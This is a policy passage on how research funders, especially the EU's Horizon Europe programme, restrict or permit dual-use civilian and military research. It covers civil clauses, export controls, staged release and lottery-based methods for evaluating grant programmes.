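Some funders restrict the purpose of research instead of choosing its subject. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme from 2021 to 2027, funds only work "with an exclusive focus on civil applications". A separate fund covers military research. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes this system in a 2026 paper on "dual-use by design" research, meaning research planned from the outset for both civilian and military uses.

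The rule affects who applies and what they promise, but a defence company can still read the papers and hire the graduates. Most military patents that cite European civilian inventions come from outside the EU.

The EU is loosening the rule. Research ministers conditionally supported dual-use projects in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. The European Parliament wanted to limit any exception to applications "primarily designed for civilian use". In December 2025, a regulation created an exception for the European Innovation Council (EIC), which finances young technology companies.

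The change took practical effect in June 2026. Companies whose AI or robots have both civilian and defence uses can now apply for EIC grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026). A new €100 million call also lets an EU programme buy shares directly in defence companies, including Ukrainian ones, for the first time.

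The next Horizon Europe programme, for 2028 to 2034, could go much further. In June 2026, member states agreed a position, set out in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), that would make "dual-use by design" a principle across the whole programme and extend the EIC's support to defence start-ups. EUA (2026), which represents more than 900 universities and rectors' conferences, would prefer to confine dual-use work to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. The rules are not yet final. A parliamentary committee voted in November for a budget of €200 billion, rather than the €175 billion the European Commission had proposed, but negotiations had yet to begin, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026).

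Dual-use by design deliberately raises the transfer rate, σ. Under the old rule, it took time for someone to notice that a crop-monitoring method could find tanks and then adapt it. Researchers who plan for both uses can choose sensors and test data to suit both. An expert report for the European Commission recommends this approach for the sake of Europe's security and prosperity, with ethics committees and incident reporting to manage the risks. Faster transfer benefits a government that wants a stronger army, but a funder who worries about foreign armies and police states should see it as a drawback, because they may end up using the same papers and companies.

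### Universities that refuse military work

Universities can impose the restriction themselves. According to SIPRI, most German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. Some politicians now see the clauses as an obstacle to rearmament. In March 2026 a court in Bavaria ruled that the state may prohibit civil clauses but may not force universities to work with the armed forces.

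A civil clause probably has most effect on work that needs close cooperation, such as fitting a driving system to a particular army vehicle. It has much less effect on published ideas. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an extreme example. Its 1954 convention bars it from any "concern with work for military requirements" but also requires it to make its results generally available, so any weapons laboratory can read them.

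Export controls are supposed to catch some of what civil clauses miss. They require researchers to get permission before sending listed technology abroad, but they exempt basic scientific research. In practice, officials often treat the two earliest of nine stages of technical maturity as basic. SIPRI thinks relying on these stages may stop working if early research is planned with military use in mind. It suggests that funding agencies add export questions to their application forms or, where relevant, fund only organisations that have a system for complying with the controls. Either would cost little, although the authorities have trouble finding and advising small companies founded by researchers.

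### Licences and staged release

A funder can also put conditions on the results. Licences did little to protect the face and campus datasets, but a funder has the most bargaining power before it pays, and can at least insist on a strict licence then. After the final payment, its main remedy is to refuse the next application, unless it is willing to sue.

Paying in stages lets a funder keep that power for longer. The EU member states' text already provides for the EIC to support risky projects in stages or stop them, and it allows grant agreements to adjust the duty to publish for reasons such as economic security. A foundation could copy both provisions. In a crop-monitoring project, it might first pay for a model that uses coarse satellite images and have independent specialists test how well it finds vehicles. The foundation would pay for sharper drone images only if the coarse ones proved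 inadequate for farming, and might then share them with approved agricultural institutes instead of publishing them.

Staged release suits security software particularly well. DARPA could have given the finalists' systems to the maintainers of important programs three months before anyone else, so the maintainers could repair their code first. Microsoft and its partners did something similar when they delayed publishing the weakness in DNA screening until suppliers had the update. The drawback is that defenders who aren't on the list have to wait, and there may be thousands of them. The delay is also pointless if attackers can already download a model that works equally well, so a funder should check what is freely available before deciding how long to wait.

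### An evaluation that could work

Funders could learn more from their programmes if they planned how to measure the results before choosing which projects to fund. Suppose a foundation has money for 80 projects on AI for farming and receives several hundred applications. Reviewers fund the 30 strongest and reject the weak ones, which leaves, say, 100 applications of similar quality for the last 50 places. The foundation could fill those places by lottery and later compare the applicants who won with those who lost. If it finds a lottery unacceptable, it can compare the applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as economists did with medical grants.

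Three years later, 45 of the 50 funded teams have finished the project they proposed. So have 20 of the 50 rejected teams, using money from elsewhere. Additionality is then the difference between the groups as a share of the funded successes:

(45 − 20) / 45 ≈ 0.56

With groups of this size, the true value probably lies between about 0.4 and 0.7. That is precise enough to be useful, and one medium-sized programme could produce an estimate this precise. The foundation would also ask what the other 30 rejected teams did. The money had little effect on the supply of dangerous research if most of them worked on a different crop, but a large effect if ten of them took defence contracts.

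Tracing military use is harder. Researchers would search for defence contracts, patents and staff moves in both groups, and for copies of each team's code in military projects. People who don't know which teams won grants should judge what counts as military use. If they found it for nine funded teams and five rejected ones, the grants would appear to account for four cases rather than nine, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The study would need about 300 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in military use from 10 to 18 per cent of teams. Several funders would have to pool their programmes and use the same definitions.

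A count of cases also doesn't show how much time the military saved. For each case, specialists could estimate how much longer the military project would have taken without the civilian work. The funder could then compare that with the time the grant saved farmers, and use the earlier model to judge the tradeoff.

Before the awards, the funder should also ask specialists to predict what will happen, and keep their answers sealed. Each would give a probability that someone will put a project to military use within five years. The usual score for such a forecast is

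(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.81 if military use follows and 0.01 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If one project in ten finds a military use, a person who says 10 per cent every time will average 0.09. Specialists who can't beat 0.09 have no useful ability to tell risky projects from safe ones, and a funder should stop choosing domains on their advice. This would test the assumption behind the whole strategy, that people can foresee where results will go, at the price of a few days of the specialists' time.

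If the funded teams publish their code, the rejected teams and any army can use it too. The two groups in the lottery will then look alike even if the programme had a large effect. To detect that effect, funders would have to compare whole fields. They could choose ten suitable fields, open calls in five chosen at random, and open the other five several years later. With ten fields, they could detect only a very large effect, but no comparison between individual teams can measure this kind of transfer.

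Europe could begin sooner, because the EU is changing its rules in June 2026. Researchers could compare companies that the EIC backed before and after the change, and see how many took on military customers. They would have to allow for the general rise in defence spending, perhaps by following similar companies that never applied. The EU also awards a Seal of Excellence to good proposals that it has no money to fund. The member states want to keep the seal in the next programme, which would give evaluators a list of companies that narrowly missed funding. The seal helps some holders raise money elsewhere, so they are not a perfect comparison group. Any such study would still miss secret contracts, unless defence ministries agreed to check the lists of funded companies and seal holders against their own records and release only the totals.
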